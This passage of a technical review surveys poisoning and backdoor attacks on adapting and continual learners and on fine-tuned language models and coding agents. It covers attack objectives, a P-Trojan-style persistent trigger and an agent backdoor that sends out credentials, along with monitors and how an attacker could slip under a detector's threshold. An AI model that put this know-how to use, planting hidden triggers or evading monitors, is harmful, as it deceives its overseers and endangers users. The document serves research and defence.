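The attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's share of the batch. When this share varied at random between 10% and 50%, the average success rate fell to about 60%. When most batches were near the lower end of that range, it fell to about 38%. The adapted earlier attacks reached no more than about 14% in either case. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that their attack weakens when the attacker controls only a very small share.

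### How well hidden the attack is

They measured stealth with two metrics, both computed on other users' images without the trigger. Lower values mean a stealthier attack. *Entropy drift* is the distance between the distributions of prediction entropy with and without the attack. *Augmentation inconsistency* is the change in how often the model gives different predictions for an image and a randomly altered copy of it.

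| Attack | Entropy drift | Augmentation inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box poisoning, adapted | 0.10–0.16 | 14.4–18.1 |
| Feature Collapse, adapted | 0.60–0.62 | 19.1–31.1 |
| New attack | 0.16–0.24 | 15.4–22.3 |

The ranges cover the averages on the three benchmarks. The new attack disturbs predictions far less than Feature Collapse, but slightly more than grey-box poisoning, which is less effective. The mix of predicted labels also stayed close to normal on CIFAR-10-C, with a KL divergence of 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for Feature Collapse.

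It is harder to judge whether an operator would notice the attack, because the paper doesn't report how much these measures vary between ordinary batches or how often an actual detector would raise an alarm. The stealth loss also had little effect on the two scores. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack loss alone gave an entropy drift of 0.245 and an inconsistency of 20.1, compared with 0.225 and 20.2 for the complete method. The stealth loss did help with the label counts, which had visible spikes when the attack loss was used alone.

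Another weakness is that both scores leave out the attacker's own images. An operator can't tell which images are the attacker's, so they would monitor all of them. The attacker's images filled half the batch in the main tests and had unusually low entropy, so a monitor tracking entropy over the whole batch might well react.

Other monitors estimate the error rate itself. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2025) presents an alarm for adapting models, partly because such models can collapse unnoticed, even without an attack. It treats a prediction as suspect when the model's uncertainty, 1 minus its highest class probability, exceeds a threshold, and then calculates a lower bound on the error so far. Roughly, if 30% of recent predictions are suspect, and 8% of predictions on labelled calibration data were suspect but correct, the error is at least 22%. The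 alarm sounds when this bound, after allowing for chance, exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance.

Nguyen and Nguyen didn't test their attack against this alarm, which would probably miss it. If 5% of inputs carry the trigger, misclassifying them adds at most five percentage points to the error. The attack also trains for a high probability on the wrong label, so the uncertainty on these images may be low. Schirmer and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee that limits false alarms, not missed failures.

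### Existing defences against the trigger

Entropy filters failed again, as the table shows for EATA and SAR. MedBN, which replaces the batch mean with the median, lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10-C only to between 72% and 84%. As in the test by Rifat and colleagues, the attacker prepared the images on a model with ordinary batch normalisation. But the test was unusually hard for MedBN because the attacker controlled exactly half of the batch, and the proof by Park and colleagues applies only when the attacker controls less than half. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the median would protect against a smaller share.

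A defence designed for ordinary backdoors tries to remove the trigger from each image. It reduced the patch's success rate to between 51% and 66%.

CoTTA resisted the attack best, limiting its success rate to about 13% for both triggers. When the attacker also blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious images, the rate rose to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the initial protection to CoTTA's slow averaging of weights, and the later increase to more consistent gradients that build up in the average. But CoTTA's other safeguards may also have contributed.

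### How it differs from an ordinary backdoor

An ordinary backdoor attacker tampers with training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added pictures of stop signs with stickers to a training set and labelled them as speed limits. The trained model classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of a clean model's. The wave trigger comes from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), which describes a variant that alters training images but needs no false labels.

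Both attacks store the response to the trigger in the model's weights, so the trigger works later without further help from the attacker. The response can also persist through some retraining. After Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored model on clean pictures of Swedish signs, the model classified 74.9% of signs correctly without the trigger but only 61.6% with it.

The attack by Nguyen and Nguyen starts from a clean model and needs no access to training. *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack with the same advantage, aimed at models that answer questions about images. The attacker adds a fixed pattern to every image, for instance by sticking it on a camera. The model is meant to answer normally unless a question contains the trigger word "SUDO", in which case it is meant to produce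 a sentence the attacker chose. With a patterned border around the image, this worked for 89.5% of test questions on one dataset. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the attacker can switch to a new trigger by computing a new pattern, but the effect lasts only while the pattern is present.

In all of Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments, the batch contained the attacker's images, so they did not test whether the trigger keeps working once those images stop arriving. Most of the effect would probably disappear, because the attacker prepares the images in rehearsal to disturb the shared statistics, which the model recomputes for each batch. Some of it might remain in the weights. When an image with the trigger receives the target label, entropy minimisation makes the model more confident in that label, and over many attacked batches the model could learn to associate the trigger with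 the label. An experimenter could test this by attacking a long run of batches and then submitting images with the trigger among benign inputs only. On CIFAR-10-C, a success rate well above the usual 3% would mean that the attacker had planted a lasting backdoor.

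## Making a continual learner forget a chosen task

Attackers can also poison the data for a new task to make a continual learner perform badly on an old task that it learned from clean data. Researchers developed most of these attacks between 2020 and 2023 and tested them on small image benchmarks, usually handwritten digits or tiny photographs split into five to twenty tasks.

### False memories

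*Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) attacks a small network that learns five tasks with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The experiments use two versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Permuted MNIST is the shuffled-pixel test from the original EWC experiments. In split MNIST, each task is to tell two digits apart.

The attacker marks 1% of the training images for a later task with a small grey square in the corner and gives them a false label. The attacker then adds the square to test images from task 1, which the model learned before the attack began. The table shows the accuracy on task 1 after all five tasks.

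| Benchmark | Poisoned tasks | No square in test images | Square in half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2 to 5 | 98.0% | 68.6% |
| Permuted MNIST | 4 and 5 | 98.0% | 90.4% |
| Permuted MNIST | 5 only | 98.1% | 91.4% |
| Split MNIST | 2 to 5 | 98.6% | 76.1% |
| Split MNIST | 4 and 5 | 98.3% | 76.0% |
| Split MNIST | 5 only | 96.4% | 75.1% |

The last column covers an even mix of marked and unmarked images. If the unmarked half kept its usual accuracy, the model classified about 39% of marked images correctly on permuted MNIST when the attacker poisoned four tasks, and about 85% when the attacker poisoned only the last task. On split MNIST, it classified about 54% correctly in both cases. With two classes, that is close to what the model would score by giving every marked image the same label, so poisoning a single task was enough on split MNIST.

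The model still recognises task 1 almost perfectly when the square is absent, so what Umer and colleagues call forgetting is more accurately a backdoor that carries over from one task to another. They also argue that EWC preserves the false link between square and label just as it preserves correct knowledge. Their experiments can't confirm this, because they poisoned the last task in every scenario, so no clean training followed.

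A follow-up, *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022), uses a trigger that people can't see. On digits, it is a frame five pixels wide that brightens the edge of the image by 3% of the brightness range. The attacker poisons 1% of the data in the last task only. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to every task 1 image except those already in the attacker's chosen class.

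On rotated digits, accuracy on task 1 fell from 88% to 10% with EWC and from 88% to 14% with synaptic intelligence (SI), a similar method that estimates each weight's importance during training. For two generative replay learners, which rehearse imitations of old data, it fell from 95% and 97% to 11%. The remaining accuracy of about 10% matches the share of images in the chosen class. Accuracy on the other tasks changed by two percentage points at most. The attack also worked against generative replay on colour photographs from two datasets, where the learners gave at least 98% of the marked images the attacker's label. To attack replay learners, the attacker hides marked images from the old task in the new task's data, and so needs some of the old data.

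### Why a weight penalty can leave forgetting cheap

The EWC penalty only approximates the harm to the old task. Moving a weight by a distance d from its old value costs (λ/2) · F · d², where F is the weight's estimated importance. With F = 0.1 and λ = 1, moving the weight by 3 costs

½ · 0.1 · 3² = 0.45

whatever the true loss on the old task. Suppose, for illustration, that the old task's loss really rises by 0.05d² + 0.1d⁴. For a small move of 0.1, the penalty is 0.00050 and the true rise is 0.00051, so the approximation is excellent. For a move of 3, the true rise is 8.55, or 19 times the penalty. With the usual classification loss, an average rise of that size means that the model typically gives the correct class a probability below 1 in 5,000. It has forgotten the task, yet training will accept the move if it lowers the new task's loss by slightly more than 0.45.

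Ordinary data may never push this weight so far, but an attacker can look for data that do. The operator could raise λ to 20, which would increase the penalty to 9, but every useful change would also be penalized 20 times as heavily. The penalty is also computed separately for each weight, so it misses cases where moving either of two weights alone is harmless but moving both is harmful.

### Forgetting without a trigger

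Later attacks make the model fail on ordinary images from an old task. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the attacker has the current model and training data from every task. The attacker trains a second network to add noise to the new task's images, changing each pixel by at most 0.2 of the brightness range. The training objective rewards a higher loss on one chosen old task and penalises any change in the model's predictions on the others.

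On permuted MNIST, a network with no protection against forgetting ended the five tasks with 80.6% accuracy on task 1. EWC raised this to 90.3%. Random noise in the last task's images lowered EWC's accuracy slightly, to 86.6%, but the crafted noise lowered it to 60.1%. The crafted noise lowered SI's accuracy from 91.0% to 51.9%, while random noise did not lower it. Under attack, both protected learners forgot much more than the unprotected network did without an attack. When task 1 was the target, accuracy on the other four tasks fell by less than 2.5 percentage points.

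The split MNIST results are less informative. EWC classified only 43% of task 1 examples correctly even without an attack, so there was little to erase. Accuracy on the other tasks also varied unpredictably.

### PACOL

Liu and Ditzler start from a cruder method, *label flipping*. The attacker takes images from the old task, gives them wrong labels and mixes them into the data for later tasks. As the model learns to fit these examples, its loss on the old task rises. But anyone who inspects the data can see the false labels, and the images may look out of place, as a picture of a 0 would in a task that contains only 8s and 9s.

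PACOL avoids both problems with *gradient matching*. Training responds to an example only through its gradient, so two sets of examples with the same gradient change the weights in the same way. The attacker takes ordinary images from the new task, keeps their correct labels Y_new, and adjusts the pixels to

minimise over X_adv: dist( ∇L(X_adv, Y_new), ∇L(X_old, Y_wrong) )

The second gradient is the one that label flipping would produce. For digits, the distance is the squared difference between the two gradients. For photographs, it depends only on the angle between them, not their sizes. Because gradients change as the model learns, the attacker makes 40 rounds of pixel changes, updates the model on the poison, and repeats this cycle 10 or 15 times so that the images work at several stages of training.

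The poisoned data then contain no false labels and no old images, but the attacker still needs examples of the old task to compute the gradient that the poison should imitate. In the white-box version, these examples are the real training data. In the grey-box and black-box versions, the attacker uses a separate sample from the same task and a surrogate model.

The table gives accuracy on task 1 when poison made up 3% of the data for tasks 4 and 5. Online EWC is a variant that keeps one running penalty for all earlier tasks.

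| Benchmark | Learner | No attack | PACOL, white-box | PACOL, black-box | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | EWC | 63.2% | 58.2% | 61.8% | 41.1% |
| Rotated digits | Online EWC | 64.8% | 58.2% | 59.4% | 41.9% |
| Rotated digits | SI | 54.5% | 49.3% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Rotated digits | Generative replay | 93.3% | 84.7% | 88.2% | 22.4% |
| Split digits | Generative replay | 87.1% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 8.9% |
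| Split house numbers | Generative replay | 71.0% | 65.0% | 61.6% | 20.1% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Generative replay | 78.3% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 71.9% |

Label flipping does far more damage than PACOL in every row. Liu and Ditzler report that white-box PACOL does the most harm, but the black-box version did at least as much in four of these seven tests. They did not test random noise of the same size, so some of PACOL's smaller effects, such as the two-point loss on CIFAR-10, could come simply from training on disturbed images.

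They conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable than the weight-penalty methods, which is surprising because replay should keep training the model on the correct labels. Under label flipping, the drop is much larger for generative replay. But the weight-penalty learners forgot much of task 1 even without an attack, and they used a different kind of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay.

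PACOL is harder to detect than label flipping, but it does not evade every filter. In a test on rotated 0s and 1s, a filter removed the 5% of training images farthest from their class average. This eliminated 98.5% of the examples with flipped labels but only 7.8% of PACOL's, little better than the 5% that random removal would catch. On CIFAR-10, a filter that drew a boundary around normal data in the network's internal features caught 57.7% of PACOL's examples.

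### BrainWash

The attackers in Han and colleagues and in Liu and Ditzler need examples of the old task, but the attacker in *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) has none. This attacker has the model's current weights and the full training data for the next task, but doesn't know which method protects the model from forgetting. The attack also has a broader goal, which is to damage all the earlier tasks at once.

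The attacker first reconstructs a substitute for the old data by *model inversion*. For a chosen old class y, the attacker adjusts the pixels of a set of images until the model assigns them to that class. Many meaningless patterns would also satisfy the model, so the attacker minimises

L(x, y) + a · roughness(x) + b · ‖x‖ + c · Σ_l ( ‖μ_l − m_l‖² + ‖σ_l² − v_l‖² )

The constants a, b and c set the weight of each term. The roughness and size terms favour images that look natural. The last term compares the mean and variance that the reconstructed images produce at each batch normalisation layer l with the values m_l and v_l stored in training. These statistics protect an adapting model from other users' inputs, but here they reveal information about the old data.

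The attacker then chooses the noise δ for the new task's images by solving a two-level problem:

maximise over δ: Σ L(x̂, ŷ; θ(δ)), with every pixel change at most ε

where θ(δ) = argmin over θ of Σ L(x_new + δ, y_new; θ)

Here x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructed images and their labels. The lower line is the victim's training on the poisoned task, and the upper line measures the damage it does to the old tasks. An exact solution would require tracing the effect of every pixel through all of training. Abbasi and colleagues instead simulate a single gradient step from the current weights, measure the loss on the reconstructed images, adjust the noise and repeat. The simulation leaves out the victim's protective penalty because the attacker doesn't know it.

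A "reckless" attacker solves this problem as it stands. A "cautious" attacker expects the operator to check performance on the new task, so it subtracts a multiple of the loss on that task's clean images from the objective. This favours noise that harms performance on the old tasks but preserves it on the new one.

The experiments covered five learners that penalise weight changes in different ways. The attack poisoned every image in the last task. The table shows forgetting on miniImageNet, a set of small photographs split into ten tasks. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on the old tasks, in percentage points, from when the model learned each one to the end of training. "Noise" means random noise within the same limit as the poison.

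| Learner | Clean | Noise, 0.1 | Cautious, 0.1 | Reckless, 0.1 | Noise, 0.3 | Cautious, 0.3 | Reckless, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 3.9 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 14.6 | 27.9 | 34.4 |
| AFEC | 1.3 | 1.4 | 14.7 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 38.2 |
| ANCL | 1.8 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| MAS | 6.7 | 6.9 | 25.7 | 30.3 | 18.8 | 39.8 | 38.4 |
| RWALK | 5.6 | 8.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 22.6 | 21.4 | 27.4 |

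The results at the smaller limit are the best evidence that the crafted noise works, because random noise of that size hardly increased forgetting. At a limit of 0.3, random noise did considerable harm. RWALK forgot slightly less under the cautious attack than under random noise, and on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) even the reckless attack harmed it less than random noise did.

Abbasi and colleagues describe ANCL and RWALK as the most resistant learners. The CIFAR-100 results contradict this for ANCL, which had 30.4 points of forgetting under the reckless attack at 0.3, the most of any learner.

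At the 0.1 limit on miniImageNet, the cautious attack lowered accuracy on the new task from 56.8% to 42.5% for EWC and from 74.5% to 34.8% for ANCL. An operator with clean test images and a rough idea of what accuracy to expect would probably notice the drop.

The attack worked about as well with reconstructed old data as with the real data. With EWC on CIFAR-100, forgetting was 5.2 points without an attack, 28.2 when the attacker used the real old data, and 28.8 with reconstructions. Reconstructions made without the extra terms gave 23.6. Deleting old data for privacy therefore gives little protection against this attack if the attacker can read the weights.

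Raising the penalty λ reduced forgetting only slightly and made the learner much less accurate overall, which fits the weight-penalty example. In a longer sequence of 20 tasks, the attack caused 17.5 points of forgetting when it hit the tenth task and 14.0 when it hit the last, compared with about 1 to 2 points for clean data.

### Why the operator may not notice

Han and colleagues point out that weight-penalty methods keep no old data, so the operator has nothing to test old tasks on. The operator sees good accuracy on the new task and releases the model, and the damage appears only when someone uses it for the old task. Keeping a small clean test set from each task would reveal this damage, but not a false memory, which appears only when the trigger is present.

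Accuracy on the new task can also mislead the operator. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, note that operators usually split one delivery of data into training and validation sets. If the supplier poisoned the whole delivery, the validation images carry the same poison and the model does reasonably well on them. It is also hard for the operator to know what accuracy to expect on a task that nobody has trained on before.

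### Later tests with weaker attackers

Pawlak and colleagues also tested a much more limited attacker, who supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. This attacker can't compute gradients and instead blurs the images. The *base* attack blurs every image in the task. The *bait* attack blurs only the images in half the classes, so the model can learn to tell classes apart by blur instead of content.

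The main victim was a learner that trains each new version of the model to reproduce the old version's outputs. The attacker poisoned the third of five CIFAR-10 tasks, each with two classes. The table gives final accuracy on the tasks before and after the poisoned one. The baselines are joint training, where the model sees all the classes at once, and a learner that stores 2,000 old examples.

| Training method | Tasks | Clean | Base | Bait |
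|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual, no stored data | Before | 62.3% | 59.1% | 43.8% |
| Continual, no stored data | After | 63.9% | 65.4% | 50.2% |
| Joint | Before | 93.4% | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| Joint | After | 92.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Continual, stored examples | Before | 73.9% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Continual, stored examples | After | 86.4% | 86.9% | 86.9% |

The same blurred images do almost no harm to other classes in joint training, so the damage comes from learning the poisoned task in isolation. The bait attack also impairs tasks the model hasn't learned yet. But the attack requires control of nearly the whole task. Its effect was much weaker when the attacker blurred 80% of the images in the chosen classes instead of all of them.

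Increasing the protective penalty tenfold raised the accuracy lost on old tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points and lowered the accuracy lost on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 points. A stronger penalty also preserves more of the old knowledge to begin with, so more of it can be lost.

In the PACOL experiments, stored examples appear to protect both old and future tasks, unlike generated imitations. Training on real images with correct labels corrects the weights directly, whereas a generator has to learn what the old data looked like and may leave out details. According to Pawlak and colleagues, a 2023 attack by Kang, Shi and Zhang exploits this weakness with a pattern that the generator fails to reproduce. But the PACOL tests guaranteed that the store contained only clean images from the earlier tasks, which the researchers call unrealistic. In *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani, 2026), an insider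 who controls only which stored examples the model rehearses can increase forgetting without altering any of them.

In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) poisoned one class to stop the model from learning a later one. They tested two learners that store examples, iCaRL and ER-ACE, and DER, which adds a new feature extractor for each task and freezes the old ones. Their simplest attack gives all the images of one class the label of a class the model has not yet seen, such as labelling every 2 as "9". When the real 9s arrive, the model has already learned to associate that label with 2s. This lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62 percentage points for iCaRL on MNIST and by up to 40 for DER on CIFAR-10.

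A second attack keeps the labels but replaces all the images of the earlier class with images of the later one. It increased forgetting by up to about 25 percentage points in all three learners. But Kluss and Bunzel measured this forgetting on the poisoned class, so the result doesn't show that stored examples fail to protect an old task learned from clean data.

The subtler attacks, which make small pixel changes to images of the earlier class and leave the later class clean, mostly failed. For iCaRL, one of them improved accuracy on the later class in five of eight tests. The small changes reliably blocked learning only when the attacker made them to the victim class's own training images, which is ordinary data poisoning.

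### Rolling back a suspicious task

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence that saves the weights before each task and restores them if the task looks poisoned. To check for poisoning, the operator runs the task's data through the model before and after training, measures how far the average activations moved in each layer, and adds up these distances layer by layer. The running total grows more steeply with poisoned data than with a task known to be clean, so the operator uses the clean task to set a threshold.

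With one such threshold, the method caught 80% of base attacks and 60% of bait attacks. A slightly lower threshold caught 85% and 70%, and still passed 97.8% of the clean tasks. The reported share of poisoned tasks in this test is 8%, but the percentages fit a test with 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, where a single poisoned task changes the detection rate by five points. After a false alarm, the operator discards everything the model learned from a clean task.

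The detector was designed for heavily blurred data and was not tested on PACOL or BrainWash. An attacker who knew about the detector and had the model's weights could add the distance it measures to the attack's objective, then search for noise that causes forgetting while keeping that distance below the detector's threshold.

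## Backdoors that survive further training

The false-memory experiments left open whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) tested this by planting backdoors in the first task and keeping all later tasks clean. Ordinary backdoors faded, so the paper introduced two that last.

### Why ordinary backdoors fade

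The fading experiment used CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, and learning without forgetting (LwF), which trains each new version of the model to reproduce the old version's outputs. Guo and colleagues tried three existing backdoors: the fixed patch from *BadNets*, a trigger that varies from image to image, and a nearly invisible pattern on correctly labelled images. All three worked after task 1 and failed after two or three more tasks. Heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the prediction show that, given a picture of a dog with the trigger in one corner, the model at first relied on the trigger and predicted "cat", but later relied on the dog's face. The decline was gradual, and the three backdoors still averaged 73% to 75% success over the five tasks.

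Clean training data contain no triggers, so the backdoor erodes only as a side effect of other learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean training step as

L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η (g_bd · g_clean)

L_bd is the loss on inputs with the trigger, counting the attacker's chosen output as correct, so it is low while the backdoor works. The gradients of this loss and of the ordinary loss are g_bd and g_clean, and η is the learning rate. Each clean training step weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, which makes their dot product negative, and strengthens it if they point in broadly the same direction. For example, if both gradients have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, and η is 0.01, each step raises L_bd by 0.005.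 At that rate, 200 steps would raise it by 1, enough to cut the probability of the attacker's label from 98% to 36%.

Methods that limit forgetting can protect a backdoor from this erosion, as Umer and colleagues argued for EWC. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to replay and to learners that freeze the modules for old tasks. Replay teaches the backdoor again if the stored examples include poisoned ones, and freezing stops later training from overwriting a backdoor in the frozen modules.

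However, limiting forgetting doesn't always protect a backdoor, since all three ordinary backdoors faded under LwF. Whether a backdoor survives depends largely on which weights it uses.

### Tying the trigger to stable neurons

Guo and colleagues therefore looked for parts of a network that barely change as it learns new tasks. In a small network trained on split digits, the weights moved less with EWC (3.93 on the paper's scale) than with A-GEM (9.52), a method that stores old examples and uses them to restrict each update. No single layer was the most stable under every method, so an attacker can't pick a layer in advance.

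Individual neurons, the units that each compute one activation, were a better guide to what stays stable. After a ResNet-18 had learned the first CIFAR-10 task with A-GEM, Guo and colleagues picked the 200 neurons that mattered most to that task and 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones by 0.36. Another measurement in the same paper gives 0.30 and 0.90, a smaller ratio, but the important neurons still changed less. Any two tasks shared at most 6.4% of the neurons they relied on, so later tasks mostly used other neurons, which helps explain the stability.

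In the *latent* attack, the attacker controls the whole training process for one task and has no influence on the others. With access to a single task, the attacker can't observe which neurons will stay stable, but can measure which ones matter to that task. The measure is the importance estimate F from EWC. The attacker slightly shifts the weights of the most important neurons and trains them to respond to the trigger, using the loss

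L = L(triggered images, target label) + max(0, L(clean images, correct labels) − ε)

The second term is zero while the loss on clean images stays below ε, so training concentrates on the backdoor until performance on those images starts to drop.

A comparison with random neurons provides the best evidence that the choice of neurons matters. In 20 runs, the loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when the attacker used important neurons. With random neurons, it rose sharply as soon as the second task began.

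In the *blind* attack, the attacker instead alters the code that computes the loss, perhaps in a public software library, and never sees the data or runs the training. The altered code creates triggered examples during training and adds their loss to the ordinary one. It also adds a penalty when the combined loss on an earlier task rises by more than about 5%. The victim runs this code for every task, so the attack keeps influencing the model. Compared with the latent attack's success, its success after later tasks is therefore weaker evidence that a backdoor can survive clean training.

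### How long the backdoors lasted

Guo and colleagues tested both attacks on six learners: EWC, SI, LwF, A-GEM, generative replay and XdG, which activates a different subset of neurons for each task. The trigger was a small black square in the corner of 5% of the images in task 1. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the six learners for a ResNet-18, and the average loss of clean accuracy under the latent attack.

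| Benchmark | Tasks | Latent attack success | Blind attack success | Clean accuracy lost, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split digits | 5 | 89–93% | 94–99% | 5.3 points |
| Permuted digits | 10 | 85–93% | 88–97% | 3.0 points |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 | 82–93% | 89–95% | 3.7 points |

A smaller network gave similar success rates. The attack lowers clean accuracy only modestly, but the drop might be visible on an easy benchmark. On split digits, the accuracy of EWC with the ResNet-18 fell from about 100% to 92%, and an operator who knew what to expect would probably investigate. Generative replay was only 37% accurate on permuted digits without an attack, so the attack's success there is weak evidence about learners that anyone would use.

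When the attacker started at a later task instead of the first, success fell by less than two percentage points on average with each further task. The latent attack also worked with less regular triggers. A square with random colours in a random position lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 by 5 points with LwF and 2 with generative replay. On 200 real photographs containing an orange ball, the attack succeeded 86% and 82% of the time. In a text classifier that learned ten pairs of newsgroup topics, adding a baseball player's name to posts about hockey made the model label them as baseball 93.4% of the time on average and 85% of the time after the tenth task.

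The tests against defences are more limited. SentiNet looks for a region of the image that determines the prediction and checks whether pasting it onto other images produces the same label. I-BAU searches for small input changes that would activate a backdoor, then retrains the model to resist them. The latent attack's success rate fell from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and 88% with I-BAU. But Guo and colleagues had added a term to the attacker's loss to evade each defence, and they tested only one network with one learner. The results show that an attacker who knows about a defence can prepare for it, but not how well either defence would work against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The share of triggered images that SentiNet flagged would be a more useful measure of that defence, but the paper doesn't report it.

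The latent attack may also depend on the models being told which task each image belonged to, which left them only two classes to choose between on the split benchmarks. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the attack to models that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. These models learned 20 to 35 tasks, and the attacker controlled only the first. After the last task, the latent attack succeeded 78% to 85% of the time when the model was told the task, but only 3% to 6% of the time when it had to choose among all the classes it had learned. In the latter setting, the attack also badly reduced the model's accuracy, in one case from 78% to 39%. Part of this failure may come from applying an attack designed for images to a different kind of data, but the original experiments don't rule out the same weakness in image models.

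### Language models fine-tuned by their users

Developers often download a public language model and continue training it, or *fine-tune* it, for their own purposes. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, study an attacker who publishes such a model with a backdoor and has no further access to it. Their attack, P-Trojan, chooses the trigger so that clean training will tend to preserve the backdoor. It searches for a short string of tokens (words or word fragments) that maximises

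cos(g_bd, g_clean) = (g_bd · g_clean) / (‖g_bd‖ ‖g_clean‖)

A higher value means that learning the ordinary task and the backdoor change the model in more similar directions. To save computation, Cui and colleagues measure these gradients at the output of the model's last layer instead of over its billions of weights. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of clean and triggered prompts. In the experiments, 40% of the prompts are triggered. Such a large share is possible because the attacker runs this stage.

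The ordinary task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, and the backdoor made the model refuse to answer. After release, the user first trained the model on clean film reviews, as someone might to remove a suspected backdoor, and then on mathematics and programming problems. The comparison included a trigger made of rare words, in the style of *BadNets*; a trigger optimised only for immediate success; and BadEdit, which edits the weights directly. The table gives attack success rates for two of the three models.

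| Attack | Qwen2.5-1.5B: at release | After clean reviews | After maths and code | LLaMA3.2-1B: at release | After clean reviews | After maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Optimised for immediate success | 100% | 4% | 17% | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

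P-Trojan also kept 99% success in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters). BadEdit kept almost as large a share of its initial success, but it worked only about half the time to begin with. P-Trojan's advantage over earlier attacks is therefore its combination of persistence and near-perfect success.

These results are also direct evidence that preventing forgetting can preserve a backdoor. During the maths and programming stage, the user mixed in some clean film reviews so that the 1.5-billion-parameter model would not forget how to judge them. With this replay, P-Trojan's success stayed at 100% and accuracy on reviews at 88%, compared with 67% and 81% without it. Freezing part of the model also kept success at 100%, but left the model poor at programming. The replayed reviews contained no triggers, so the backdoor survived because it was tied to a skill that the user wanted to keep.

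Gradient alignment is only part of the explanation. In the smallest model, the cosine was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the rare-word trigger. Since both are positive, the one-step formula predicts that clean training would strengthen both backdoors, but the rare-word trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70% during training on clean reviews. The gradients may have come to point in opposing directions as training went on, and alignment at the last layer may differ from alignment over all the weights.

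P-Trojan reduced ordinary performance in only one of the three models. After all the fine-tuning, the backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41% of the maths problems, compared with 59% for a model that never had a backdoor. A detector that examines internal activations caught 99% of triggered prompts but also flagged 10% of clean ones. Cui and colleagues consider that false-alarm rate too high for practical use, but an operator could send flagged prompts to a second check instead of rejecting them.

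Li and colleagues found that the approach also works on other models, but less often. Their adapted version of P-Trojan succeeded 58% to 68% of the time when the model had to choose among all its classes. Their own attack also aligns the gradients, and it keeps the trigger's effect similar as information passes along the links. It succeeded at least 95% of the time after the last task and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The strongest of the five defences they tried reduced the success rate to about 90% on one dataset, but lowered the model's accuracy by 8 to 9 points.

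### Coding agents and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tested larger models with a training sequence closer to what developers use for *agents*, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The attacker supplies a backdoored model that sends them a file of login credentials when it reads a particular comment in a program. The developer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 clean examples of successful programming work, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks.

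The ordinary backdoor worked in every test before the developer's training. To make the *refined* version, the attacker adds a round of training before release that strengthens the backdoor and aligns it with the gradients of ordinary programming tasks. Because the attacker doesn't have the developer's data, they estimate those gradients from other examples of the same kind of task. The table gives attack success rates after each of the developer's two training stages.

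| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Refined, after fine-tuning | Refined, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The backdoor weakened mostly during fine-tuning and hardly changed during the reinforcement learning that followed. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the attack's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the rise is only six successes and could be partly chance. Reinforcement learning also ran for only 150 steps, after 3,000 fine-tuning updates, so the comparison doesn't show that it inherently weakens backdoors less.

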